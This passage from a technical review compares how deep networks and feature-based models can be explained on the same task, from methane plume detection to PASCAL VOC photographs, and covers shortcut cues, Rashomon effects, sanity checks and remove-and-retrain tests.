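where $\psi_j$ is the credit of feature $j$, the denominator is the feature's change from the reference, and $c_{ij}$ is the part of that change due to pixel $i$. If a feature with a credit of 0.4 rose by 3, of which one pixel contributed 2 and another 1, the pixels get 0.27 and 0.13. The method averages the results over many references.

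The test closest to the methane problem used a convolutional network and boosted trees to recognise handwritten zeros. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by G-DeepSHAP changed the output more than deleting those ranked highest by KernelSHAP or LIME. A sampling method did about equally well but was an order of magnitude slower than G-DeepSHAP.

The proportional split is fast but only approximate. If the tree's output jumps when the feature in the example rises by more than 1.5, the first pixel is enough to trigger the jump and the second has no effect, so their Shapley values are 0.4 and 0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and recommend the method for debugging and for finding leads to study more closely.

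In another of their experiments, a bank's model relied on a fraud score and a credit score from other models. Explaining the bank's model alone showed that the scores mattered, but not why. Tracing the attributions back through the other models revealed the information behind the scores, such as the time since an applicant's last missed payment. The plume score in the methane trees is a similar input, and G-DeepSHAP could trace its attribution to the methane pixels that the first network used.

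The other engineered features are harder to trace back to pixels. An attribution method can handle the formula for a correlation, but many features also depend on the plume outline, and the published method has no rule for tracing credit through that step. The tracing method has to suit the features, as in the work that traces scores back to pixels for Fisher vectors, an older kind of image description.

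### Describing learned features by engineered ones

A network's learned features can also be translated into those in the feature table. In *RAD4XCNN*, Prinzi, Militello and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish benign from malignant breast lesions in ultrasound images, and also computed 474 radiomic features. They calculated the rank correlation between each learned feature and each radiomic feature over the images, and used the radiomic feature to describe the learned one if the correlation exceeded a threshold.

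At a correlation threshold of 0.30, 15 features of a ResNet-50 correlated with the radiomic features called energy and total energy, but only two did at 0.45. Energy is the sum of squared pixel values, so it grows with both the brightness and the size of a lesion. There were no correlations for a vision transformer, a network that does not rely on convolution, so the method provided no description of it.

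Even the highest threshold, a correlation of 0.45, is weak evidence of a shared meaning, because it leaves about 80% of the variation in ranks unexplained. The radiomic classifiers also reached only 51% to 61% accuracy on images from a second hospital, compared with 73% for the ResNet-50, so the network had evidently learned something that they had not. A correlation also does not show that the network's classification step uses the learned feature. Finally, the method ignores negative correlations, although a perfect negative correlation would carry the same information as a perfect positive one.

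Two features can correlate only because both track the label. If each differs by 1.5 standard deviations between two equally common classes and they are otherwise unrelated, their correlation is 0.36. The radiomic features here probably separated the classes too weakly to produce a correlation that large, but some methane features may separate them strongly enough. Anyone who applies the method to ResNet-18 should therefore calculate the correlations separately for plumes and artifacts. A learned feature that closely followed the methane–albedo correlation within both classes would be some evidence that the network compares the two patterns.

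### Training one model to imitate the other

Cheong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, approximated a whole deep classifier with a model that uses measured features. The deep network, YOLO, classified white blood cells from microscope images. Software then outlined each cell and its nucleus and measured 17 features of size, shape, colour and texture. The researchers trained a random forest on these features to predict YOLO's classifications instead of the human labels, and used SHAP to measure how much each feature contributed to the forest's predictions.

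The forest does not reproduce YOLO perfectly, and the explanation includes the difference as a separate term:

$$f_{\text{YOLO}}(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\phi_0$ is the forest's baseline, $\phi_i$ is the attribution to feature $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is YOLO's probability minus the forest's. If YOLO outputs 0.98 and the forest 0.90, the features account for the forest's 0.90, and users see the remaining 0.08 as "other reasons".

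The forest and YOLO gave the same class for 98.9% of cells. The mismatch averaged 0.04 when they agreed and were correct, and was substantially larger for the 1.1% of cells where they disagreed. Cheong and colleagues suggest reviewing more closely any cell with a mismatch above 0.1.

The mismatch between the two models' predictions is worth reporting, but a small mismatch does not show that the models use the same evidence. YOLO was correct for 99.8% of cells, and a forest trained directly on the human labels, without using YOLO, was correct for about 99%. Two models this accurate must agree on nearly 99% of cells, whatever evidence they use. Cheong and colleagues caution that the forest does not represent YOLO's internal workings and that YOLO may still use shortcuts. They also trained the forest only on cells whose measured area was close to the average for their type, so its explanations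 may fit unusual cells less well.

Imitation would be more informative for methane, where ResNet-18 makes far more errors. One forest could learn to predict ResNet-18's probabilities from the 41 features, and another could learn to predict the human labels. If the first forest reproduced many more of ResNet-18's errors than the second, the features would capture something specific to that network. A large mismatch between the first forest and ResNet-18 would mean either that the network uses information missing from the features or that the forest failed to learn the relationship.

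### One intervention for both models

All three translations make the comparison more approximate. It's simpler to change the same physical quantity in the same patch for both models and measure how their outputs respond.

The first step is to group the inputs by physical quantity. Jullum and colleagues recommend this when a few data sources produce many engineered features. Some features belong to two groups, such as the correlation between methane and albedo. Chen and colleagues count a shared feature in each of its groups, then scale all the groups down so that their total still matches the output. For example, if methane alone has an attribution of 0.2, albedo alone 0.1 and their correlation 0.3, the methane and albedo groups start at 0.5 and 0.4 and are scaled down to 0.33 and 0.27.

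Intervening on the image channels makes such a rule unnecessary. The analyst replaces a patch's albedo channel with the one from another patch, recomputes the 41 features from the altered channels, and runs both models. The mean albedo and the methane–albedo correlation then change together, while features that do not involve albedo stay the same. The replacement should come from similar terrain, since a wetland with the brightness of a desert would be implausible. Replacing the methane channel takes an extra step because the first network has to produce a new plume score and outline.

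The result for each patch and model is the change in the predicted probability of a plume, averaged over perhaps 50 replacements. If the average size of this change is 0.12 for ResNet-18 and 0.04 for the random forest, and their outputs vary about equally overall, then ResNet-18 relies more on albedo, regardless of the attribution rankings. If the changes are about equal, the difference in rank came from how the attributions were computed or combined. Some differences are built into the models. For example, replacing the altitude channel cannot affect the random forest, because none of its features uses that channel.

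A second intervention is to apply the rotation test proposed for ResNet-18 to the albedo channel alone. This can also change the trees' output, because the rotation alters the methane–albedo correlation near the plume. If ResNet-18's output changes much more than the trees' output, it uses spatial information about albedo that the features do not capture. Both interventions create patches that no satellite recorded, and a network's output may change simply because the patches are unusual. Rotating a channel that should not matter, such as the precision of the methane measurement, would give a rough estimate of this effect.

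## What other same-task comparisons have found

Kurchaba and Schuit concluded that their tree models make up for missing spatial information by relying on more of the other features. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) had similarly concluded in *Analyzing Classifiers* that a feature-based classifier of photographs makes up for its lack of depth by using the background. Both models they compared are long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because a follow-up study tested several of its findings by altering the images. Later studies of cold atoms, mammograms and internet domain names compare the two approaches in other ways.

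### Fisher vectors and a deep network

The task came from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in which classifiers detect 20 kinds of object. The feature-based model used Fisher vectors, a leading method before deep networks displaced it. The follow-up study, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), gives the model's settings in detail.

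The software first computes SIFT descriptors, each of which summarizes the edge directions in a small patch as 128 numbers. A typical photograph yields about 69,000 descriptors because the patches overlap and come in four sizes. The software compresses each descriptor to 80 numbers and compares it with 256 clusters fitted to the descriptors of the training images. For each cluster, it records how strongly the descriptor belongs to the cluster, how far each of the 80 numbers lies from the cluster's mean, and how the square of that distance compares with the cluster's usual spread. That makes 161 numbers per cluster, or 41,216 in total.

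Averaging these numbers over all descriptors gives the Fisher vector. The model computes one vector for the whole photograph, one for each of three strips and one for each quarter, about 330,000 numbers in total. A linear support vector machine for each kind of object then computes a score from them. People designed the descriptors and the averaging, but the prototypes come from the data, and no single number has a meaning as clear as "plume elongation". A ranking of these features would be useless, so the explanation has to be given in terms of pixels.

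The deep model was an eight-layer convolutional network without skip connections. Bach and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and trained it further on PASCAL VOC photographs. Its mean average precision (the average precision averaged over the 20 classes) was 72.12%, compared with 59.99% for the Fisher model, and it scored higher on every class except chairs. Averaging its scores over more crops of each photograph raised its mean average precision to 75.9%.

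### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from a model's score and divides it among the units of the layer below. It then divides each unit's share among the units below that, and so on down to the pixels. The basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}}\,R_j,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ and $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to it. If a unit with a relevance of 0.6 received 2 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get 0.4 and 0.2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score.

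The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the inputs contributed 3 and −2.9, which sum to 0.1, they would get relevance scores of 18 and −17.4. Adding a constant $\varepsilon$ to the denominator prevents these extreme values but loses some of the relevance. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the scores are 1.64 and −1.58, which sum to about 0.05 instead of 0.6. Bach and colleagues used this version for the Fisher vectors, with $\varepsilon = 100$. For the network's maps, the follow-up specifies a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately. In this example, it would give the inputs 1.2 and −0.6, which keeps the total at 0.6.

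For the Fisher model, the method traces the score back to the pixels in three steps. It first breaks the support vector machine's score into a sum with one term for each number in the Fisher vector. It then divides each term among the descriptors in proportion to what they contributed. Finally, it spreads each descriptor's relevance evenly over the pixels of its patch, which makes the Fisher maps coarser than the network's.

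Bach and colleagues checked the Fisher maps by replacing up to 10,000 descriptors per photograph with random ones, starting with those the maps marked as most relevant. The model's score fell faster than when they replaced descriptors in random order. The maps therefore contain information about the model, though beating a random order is a weak test.

### Sheep, boats and horses

The paper discusses three classes in detail. The scores are average precisions.

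| Class | Fisher model | Network | Main relevance, Fisher model | Main relevance, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | Wool, and some of the grass | Outline of the sheep |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | Water below the boat | The boat |
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | Copyright tag in the corner | Horse and rider |

The sheep result is based on two photographs. It also follows largely from how the features are designed, because averaging discards positions within each area. A Fisher vector can record that a quarter of the image contains woolly patches, but not the outline they form. Relevance along the outline may mean that the network responds to the shape of a sheep, or only to the contrast between sheep and grass.

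Bach and colleagues averaged each model's relevance maps over a random sample of 47 to 177 photographs per class. For boats, the Fisher model's relevance was concentrated at the bottom of the image, where the water usually is, and the network's in the middle. Bach and colleagues predicted that the Fisher model would do much worse on boats out of the water. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested one such photograph, of a shipwreck on land. The network's map still had positive relevance along the outline of the wreck, while the Fisher model computed strong evidence against a boat and classified the photograph as an aeroplane.

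In the horse example, nearly all of the Fisher model's relevance was on a small copyright tag in the bottom left corner. When the researchers edited out the tag, the Fisher model no longer detected the horse, and the relevance in the corner disappeared. The network's score and map hardly changed.

The follow-up also added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, and the Fisher model then detected a horse. These edits are much stronger evidence than the maps because changing one thing changed the model's answer. Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared all the test set's horse photographs with and without the tag. The Fisher model had considerably higher recall on those with the tag, while the network's recall was about the same on both.

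However, the tag cannot explain most of the Fisher model's success on horses. It appears in only about a fifth of the horse photographs, and the model could not have reached an average precision of 80% without detecting many of the others. Wooden hurdles from show-jumping events were another strong cue.

### Measuring the use of context

PASCAL VOC includes a box around each object. Bach and colleagues used these boxes to measure a ratio, $\mu$, over whole classes. It is the average relevance per pixel outside the box divided by the average inside it.

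The ratio was generally higher for the Fisher model than for the network. The Fisher model used context most for boats and aeroplanes, which appear against water and sky, and a fair amount for indoor objects such as chairs and sofas. It used little context for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, whose street backgrounds do not distinguish them from each other.

The model also used little context for sheep, because wool lies inside the bounding box. A low ratio of relevance outside the box to relevance inside it therefore shows that the evidence is on or near the object, but not that the model responds to the object's shape.

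The ratio compares averages, not totals, so if a boat's box fills a tenth of the photograph and $\mu$ is 0.5, 82% of the relevance is still outside the box. The boxes also contain some background, especially around thin objects at an angle. Since the Fisher maps spread relevance over whole patches, some of an object's relevance can fall outside its box. This could matter for small objects, but the patches are far too small to explain why relevance lies on the water instead of the boat.

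### Does the shallow model compensate with context?

Bach and colleagues conclude that the Fisher model "compensates its lack of depth" with context. But depth is only one of several differences between the two models:

| | Fisher model | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier training | None | ImageNet |
| PASCAL VOC training photographs | About 5,000, from the 2007 edition | 11,530, from the 2012 edition |
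| Longest side of the photograph | Up to 480 pixels | 256 pixels, then cropped |
| Position in the image | Eight separate areas | Learned by the network |

Earlier training may matter most. ImageNet has categories for zebras and sorrel horses, so the network already had filters that responded to horse-like animals before it was trained on any PASCAL VOC photographs. The Fisher model had to learn horses from a few hundred examples, many of which contained a tag or a hurdle.

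The network was also trained on different photographs. If the tag is rarer in the 2012 edition, it would have been less useful for classification. The tag was harder to detect at the network's resolution, and the central crop used for testing removed about 6% from each side of the padded image, which can cut off part of a tag near the edge.

Dividing the photograph into areas may have encouraged the Fisher model to use context. The model describes each area with its own set of numbers, so the support vector machine can give a large weight to watery texture in the lower half or to letter-like edges in one quarter. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the different strategies to these separate areas, the small and uniform training set, and the network's earlier training. All three explanations concern how these particular models were built and trained. Only the separate areas would still matter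 for a shallow model trained differently.

To test the effect of depth, one could train the network from random weights on the 2007 photographs at the higher resolution, and train the Fisher model without the separate areas. If the network then also relied on water and tags, depth would not explain why the original network had not. A network trained on so few photographs would probably be less accurate, which would complicate the comparison because Bach and colleagues give the original network's higher accuracy as a reason it did not need context.

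Horses are the best case for the paper's argument because the two models were almost equally accurate on them. The edits show that this Fisher model relied on the tag and this network did not, but they do not show that shallow models in general compensate with context.

### The network had a shortcut too

The follow-up found a shortcut in the network with a more systematic method, spectral relevance analysis. The method shrinks the relevance map of every photograph in a class to 20 by 20 values and groups similar maps together, so people need to inspect only a few groups. It sorted the Fisher model's horse maps into four groups: one for horses and riders, one for hurdles, and two for the tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. The network's horse maps formed a single group.

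The network's relevance maps for aeroplanes fell into several groups, one with strong relevance along the top and bottom borders. The network needs square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by repeating the edge pixels, which produces plain blue bands when the plane is in the sky. Filling these bands with random noise instead lowered the aeroplane score sharply, while filling them with a uniform sky blue lowered it much less. In photographs without aeroplanes, plain padding of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score.

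Nobody had noticed this when inspecting the network's maps by eye for all 20 classes. The context ratio had not revealed it either, since aeroplanes were among the classes where the network appeared to use the least context. An average over a class can hide a cue that matters in only some images. The Fisher model could not have learned this shortcut because its photographs had no padding. Each model had picked up an accidental cue that was easy to detect in its own version of the images.

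Lapuschkin and colleagues also show that comparing accuracy on subsets of the images is not enough to tell what a model uses. Both models had higher recall on horse photographs with hurdles, which suggests that both used the hurdles. However, only the Fisher model's maps highlighted the hurdles, while the network's maps highlighted the jumping horse and the rider's knees. Horses photographed from the front in mid-jump have an unusually upright pose, which may be why the network did well on them. This explanation depends on the maps, and erasing the hurdles, as the researchers did with the tag, would test it directly.

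### Cold atoms: a feature-based model that wins

In *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, Spielman and Zwolak (2026) trained both kinds of model on images of Bose–Einstein condensates, clouds of atoms so cold that a single wave describes them. A soliton, a solitary wave that keeps its shape as it moves, often appears in these images as a dark stripe. The task was to distinguish clean stripes, partial stripes and vortices, which can look like stripes from the side.

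For the feature-based model, software fitted a Mexican-hat curve to the dip in density, separately for the top and bottom of the cloud. The fitted depth, width, position and shoulder heights became inputs to an explainable boosting machine. This model adds up one learned curve per feature, plus a few functions of feature pairs, so people can read each contribution directly, without a post-hoc method.

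Its balanced accuracy was 92.2%, or 94.3% after the researchers added transformed copies of the rare vortex images. A simple convolutional network averaged 78.3% over ten training runs, and a network designed for solitons reached 87.0% at best.

The labels give the feature-based model an advantage because an earlier classifier assigned them using parameters of the same kind of Mexican-hat fit. The boosting machine therefore received almost the same quantities that determined the labels, while the networks had to infer them from the pixels. The methane labels raise a similar concern, but there the features and labels are connected through human experts. Spielman and Zwolak also did not optimize the models' settings, which may have reduced the networks' performance more than the boosting machine's.

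Some of the gap also depends on very few images, since the networks' test set has only 27 vortices. The soliton network's recall of 0.85 corresponds to finding 23 of them, and the boosting machine's recall of 0.93 after augmentation corresponds to finding 25. The result for partial stripes is more reliable because it is based on about 160 images. There, the boosting machine without augmentation has an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.94, and the soliton network has 0.83.

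The boosting machine relied mainly on the depth of the dip in each half of the cloud and on its lopsidedness. It hardly used the one position feature for which the paper plots a curve, which makes physical sense because a soliton can occur anywhere along the cloud. Spielman and Zwolak did not apply explanation methods to the networks, so their study shows which features were sufficient for the task but not whether the networks used the same information.

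### Mammograms: texture and calcifications

Li, Thomas and Zwiggelaar (2022), in *Comparison of deep learned and texture features in mammographic mass classification*, trained a network to classify breast masses and used texture features to describe what it had learned. They computed Grad-CAM maps for the network and compared them with texture features using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much work it takes to reshape one distribution into another. The mean, the entropy (how varied the brightness values are) and the autocorrelation (how closely the image resembles a shifted copy of itself) were among the features most similar to the maps.

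As in RAD4XCNN, the similarity suggests which quantities a network may have learned but does not show that the network computes them. For example, masses are often brighter than the surrounding tissue, so a map of average brightness and a map of any other property of the mass could highlight the same place. Grad-CAM is also too coarse to separate fine texture from the region that contains it.

Li's later doctoral thesis, *Clinically-Aligned and Interpretable Approaches to Mammographic Mass Classification Using CNN-based CADx Systems*, reports that baseline networks tended to disregard the mass and rely on calcifications, small calcium deposits that may appear alongside it. This could lead to errors when a mass is the main abnormality. Li then built models that took the shape of the mass into account, in one case by adding outlines drawn by people to the training objective. Including shape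 improved accuracy, so the baseline networks had apparently not made full use of the shape information in the pixels.

### Domain names: adding the missing features

Drichel and Meyer (2023), in *False Sense of Security*, used explanations of a neural network to improve a feature-based model. Both models classify domain names, but the method would also work on images. Some malicious programs generate long lists of domain names to contact their operators, and the task is to identify which of 106 algorithms generated a given name, or whether it is harmless. A residual network that reads the characters had an F1 score of 0.787, averaged over the classes, and a random forest with 76 engineered features had 0.767.

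Drichel and Meyer took the names that only the network had classified correctly, computed the relevance of each character, and grouped similar explanations. For one algorithm, Redyms, the hyphen stood out. The forest's software could already count hyphens, but an automatic selection step had dropped this feature, probably because it helps with only a few classes. Restoring it raised the F1 score for Redyms by 53 percentage points.

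They also changed 14 features that test whether a name looks random, so that each records the underlying probability instead of only whether the name passed. All the additions together raised the forest's overall score from 0.767 to 0.775, closing about 40% of the gap to the network. One class, Redyms, accounts for nearly two thirds of the gain, because every class counts equally in the average.

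This tests an explanation better than comparing rankings does. If a network's advantage comes from information that the features lack, adding that information should improve the feature-based model, and here it did. The same test could be applied to the methane models by examining the patches that only ResNet-18 classifies correctly, adding features for whatever stands out in its attributions, and retraining the trees.

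Part of the remaining gap had causes other than missing information. Two of the algorithms generated exactly the same names, and the network happened to guess better between them. On eight algorithms the two models' F1 scores differed by more than 10 points, with the network ahead on four and the forest on the other four. Drichel and Meyer suggest that the models had learned different ways of dividing up similar names.

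The network family also learned serious shortcuts. A related network that only separates malicious from harmless names reached 99.9% accuracy. Its explanations highlighted the prefix "www.", which was more common among harmless names. When Drichel and Meyer added this prefix to malicious names the network had detected, it classified 74% of them as harmless.

### Accuracy when both kinds of model have the same data

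The largest body of evidence on accuracy comes from medicine. In *Are deep models in radiomics performing better than generic models?*, Demircioğlu reviewed 69 studies that trained both a deep model and a model with hand-crafted features on the same dataset. In internal validation, the deep model was better in about three-quarters of cases, with a median gain of 0.045 in the area under the curve. On data from outside the original study, it was better in about two-thirds of cases, with a median gain of 0.025.

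The true advantage may be smaller still. Demircioğlu warns that researchers may put more effort into tuning the deep model and may not publish the result if it does badly, either of which would inflate deep learning's measured advantage. The smaller gain on outside data could mean that deep models pick up more peculiarities of their training data. But not every study has outside data, so the two medians may describe different sets of studies.

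Models that combine both kinds of input sometimes do better than models that use only one, as Sen and colleagues found with small colour photographs. This may be because combining any two imperfect models can reduce random errors.

### Which differences recur

Few of these studies explain both kinds of model after training them on the same data:

| Comparison | Same training data | What the researchers explained |
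|---|---|---|
| Photographs | No | Both models, with different propagation rules |
| Methane | Yes | Both kinds of model, with different methods |
| Cold atoms | Yes | Feature-based model only |
| Mammograms | One network and a set of texture features | Network only |
| Domain names | Yes | Network only |
| Radiomics review | Yes | Neither (the review compares accuracy) |

The most common finding is that models rely on context or accidental cues, and it occurs in both feature-based and deep models. The evidence that feature-based models use more context comes only from the photographs. The ratio there covers all 20 classes rather than a few chosen images, but it compares only one pair of models, which were trained very differently. The methane trees' reliance on aerosol and measurement quality is not comparable, because experts chose those features as evidence about whether a plume is real.

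Texture does not separate feature-based classifiers from deep ones either. The evidence that the Fisher model uses wool comes from two photographs, while the mammography study and RAD4XCNN both relate what networks learned to texture or brightness features.

The evidence on shape is contradictory. The network for photographs seemed to use outlines, the mammography networks had to be pushed to use shape, and the boosting machine for solitons relied on shape because its features measured it. A feature-based model's use of shape evidently depends on whether someone has turned the relevant aspect of shape into a feature.

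The difference between the two kinds of model that has the best theoretical support is spatial arrangement, since a model cannot use an arrangement that its features discard. Both the photograph and methane studies interpret their maps as showing this difference. But neither included a test that rearranged the parts of an image while keeping its local content the same, so there is no direct evidence that the networks' advantage, where they have one, comes from arrangement.

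## Testing whether an apparent difference is real

Most published comparisons explain one trained model of each kind. If the network ranks albedo high and the forest ranks it low, the difference may come from the kind of model, an unusual training run, or the way the explanation method treats the albedo channel's values. Researchers can test for these causes in turn, starting with the training run.

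### Retraining models of the same kind

Networks with the same design, trained for the same task, can reach the same accuracy in different ways, which is called the Rashomon effect.

Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, trained 30 networks to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in close-up photographs of skin, with an average area under the ROC curve of 85%. They then compared attribution maps from three networks with identical areas under the curve. The maps differed by about 20% on average for both Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, as measured by SSIM, an index of structural similarity between images. For comparison, randomising the weights of the deepest layer they tested changed the Grad-CAM maps by 23% and the KernelSHAP maps by 17%. One network correctly identified a melanoma with 0.999 confidence, while another classified it as a mole with 0.996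 confidence. The second network's map highlighted the dark corners of the photograph.

Some of the 20% has other causes. KernelSHAP samples at random, so two runs on the same network and image had an average similarity of 0.92 instead of 1. Young and colleagues also used 15 different subsets of the images and varied the training settings, so the networks differed in more than their random start.

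Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, isolated the effect of the starting weights by training networks on the same examples in the same order. They trained 100 small networks on each of three tables of measurements and 20 larger ones on news texts, then kept those whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. The outputs of these networks were almost indistinguishable, but their attributions often differed widely. The size of the difference depended on how they measured it. On the simpler tables, gradient-based attributions were numerically close, but the lists of top features still differed a great deal.

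Müller and colleagues took two precautions in that study that are worth copying. They compared explanations only for inputs that both networks classified the same way, since different answers naturally have different explanations. They also checked that each explanation had converged. Some networks needed up to twelve times as many samples or steps as others, so a number that is enough for one network may be too low for another.

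To compare two families of classifiers, the analyst retrains each several times with new random seeds and a new data order. A support vector machine gives the same result each time it is trained on the same data, so the analyst also draws a new random sample of the training set for every model. Resampling shows how much the explanations depend on which patches were used for training.

Suppose swapping albedo changes the output by 0.12 in one network and 0.04 in one forest. If four more networks give 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.09, the original gap mostly reflects an unusual training run. If they give 0.10, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.14, and four more forests stay below 0.06, the two kinds of model probably do differ. Three models of each kind are too few to establish this, because even if the kind of model made no difference, all the values from one kind would exceed all those from the other 10% of the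 time. With five of each, this would happen 0.8% of the time.

For methane, the networks probably need more repeats than the forests. In Kurchaba and Schuit's cross-validation, ResNet-18's scores varied far more between folds than the random forest's, and its explanations may vary just as much.

### Orderings that all good models share

Averaging the explanations of several models can hide their disagreements. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, instead report only what all good models have in common. They start from the Rashomon set,

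$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \hat{L}(h) \le \epsilon\},$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is a class of models, $\hat{L}(h)$ is a model's average error on the data, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error the analyst will accept. One feature ranks above another only if it is more important in every model in the set. Otherwise the method leaves the pair unordered.

In a demonstration by Laberge and colleagues, five networks learned a function in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ play identical roles. The prediction they explained had equal values for the two features, so neither should have ranked higher. Four networks ranked $x_2$ first, and the average attributions were 4.65 for $x_2$ and 3.90 for $x_1$. The fifth network ranked $x_1$ first and had the second-lowest error of the five, so there was no good reason to discard its ranking. The ordering shared by all five networks places $x_1$ and $x_2$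 above $x_3$, and $x_3$ above the irrelevant $x_4$, but does not rank $x_1$ against $x_2$.

A looser limit $\epsilon$ admits more models and leaves fewer orderings that all of them share. The published method can work with the Rashomon set of random forests, but it doesn't cover residual networks. Retraining a residual network provides only a sample of its Rashomon set, so an ordering may look unanimous because nobody has trained a model that disagrees with it.

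A strong version of the albedo claim would be that every good network ranks albedo above aerosol and every good tree model does the reverse. One good network that ranks aerosol higher would refute it, though a weaker claim about averages could still be true.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

A difference that recurs in every training run could still come from the explanation method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two checks. One replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The other shuffles the training labels, trains a new network until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with the original network's. A map that hardly changes can't explain what the network learned from the data.

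Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed when random weights replaced the trained ones. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Once the top layers were random, the signed attributions from integrated gradients no longer correlated with the original ones, but their absolute values still traced the object in the photograph. This is because the method's formula includes the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so the pixels furthest from their reference values tend to get the largest absolute attributions even if the gradients are noise.

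Expected gradients multiply each gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline, and Kurchaba and Schuit ranked ResNet-18's channels by mean absolute attribution. A channel whose values vary widely could therefore rank high even in an untrained network. Albedo could be such a channel, depending on how the inputs are scaled, because deserts are much brighter than forests. Ranking the channels for a few untrained copies of ResNet-18 would show whether albedo starts near the top.

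Whether a method passes also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, both guided backpropagation and plain gradients passed. The design also lets researchers check the maps against a known answer. One network learned to name the digit in each image and another to name the shape, and the maps highlighted the object each network was trained to name.

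A similar check for the methane models would be to train both kinds to predict whether the average albedo inside the plume outline is above the median for all patches. Albedo should then dominate both explanations. If it dominates only the network's explanation, the two explanation methods treat albedo differently, and the original difference in rank is hard to trust.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) develops these checks into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that appeared to respond, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The paper argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as an estimate and test it against null models, such as networks with random weights, networks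 trained on shuffled labels, or partly trained ones. If $T$ measures the finding and there are $B$ null models, the p-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Twenty null models are just enough for the usual 5% level, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21, or 0.048.

The choice of null model can reverse a conclusion. In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers predicted whether film reviews were positive or negative from the internal values of BERT, a language model. They beat random guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better at any layer than the same classifiers applied to 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

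Shuffled labels are the best null for comparing trees with networks, because a forest has no weights to randomise. $T$ can be the difference in albedo's importance between a network and a forest, with each null value computed from a pair trained on shuffled labels. This also corrects for different chance levels, because a forest trained on shuffled labels still splits on features and so still assigns them importance. If it spread its attributions evenly over the 41 features, the four albedo features would get about 10% of the total, while an even spread over the network's 15 channels would give its one albedo channel about 7%.

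A significant result shows that the explanation reflects something the models learned, but not that it is the right explanation, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same model equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends targeted interventions to distinguish them.

### Removing information, with and without retraining

Swapping albedo between patches or editing out the copyright tag measures how much a trained model relies on that information. Retraining without albedo measures how well a model of the same kind can do the task without it. *GANMEX* (2020) notes, in discussing attribution benchmarks, that removing information at test time evaluates one particular model, while retraining evaluates a series of new models and is more informative about the dataset.

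Testing a network on altered images can give a very different result from retraining it on them first. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in a large set of photographs with a constant value. A ResNet-50 trained on intact photographs classified only 0.5% of the altered ones correctly. The same design reached 63.53% when trained from scratch on altered photographs, compared with 76.68% when trained and tested on intact ones. Most of the information needed to classify the altered photographs was still there, but the first network had not been trained on images like these.

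Hooker and colleagues used retraining to test attribution methods. They deleted the pixels that a method ranked highest from every training and test image, trained five new networks, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop after random deletion. The drop was no larger for plain gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that this benchmark favours blurry attribution maps, so a poor score may partly reflect a map's sharpness. Removing a whole channel avoids this bias because it doesn't use a map to choose which pixels to delete.

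A smaller experiment by Hooker and colleagues shows why it is useful to remove features both with and without retraining. They fitted a linear model to 16 features, only four of which depended on the label. Removing the other twelve from the fitted model's inputs quickly lowered its accuracy, but retraining without them did not. The fitted model did rely on the twelve, although Hooker and colleagues treat the first result as misleading. All 16 features shared a source of noise, and the best linear model uses the twelve to subtract that noise from the four. A retrained model did not need them because it could cancel most of the noise by combining the remaining four.

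Albedo may have a similar role in the methane task. Bright ground is no evidence of a plume, but knowing where the ground is bright helps a model to discount methane that follows the same pattern. A model retrained without albedo might get similar help from the misfit or quality value. Together, the swap and the retraining distinguish these cases:

| Swapping albedo in the finished model | Retraining without albedo | Likely explanation |
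|---|---|---|
| Large change in output | Large loss of accuracy | The model relies on albedo, and nothing else can replace it |
| Large change in output | Little loss | The model relies on albedo, but other inputs can replace it |
| Little change in output | Little loss | The model neither relies on albedo nor needs it |
| Little change in output | Large loss | Retraining went badly, since a good model that ignores albedo already exists |

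Retraining should also be repeated. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every setting because a single network's accuracy could be high or low by chance.

### Giving one network another's pixels

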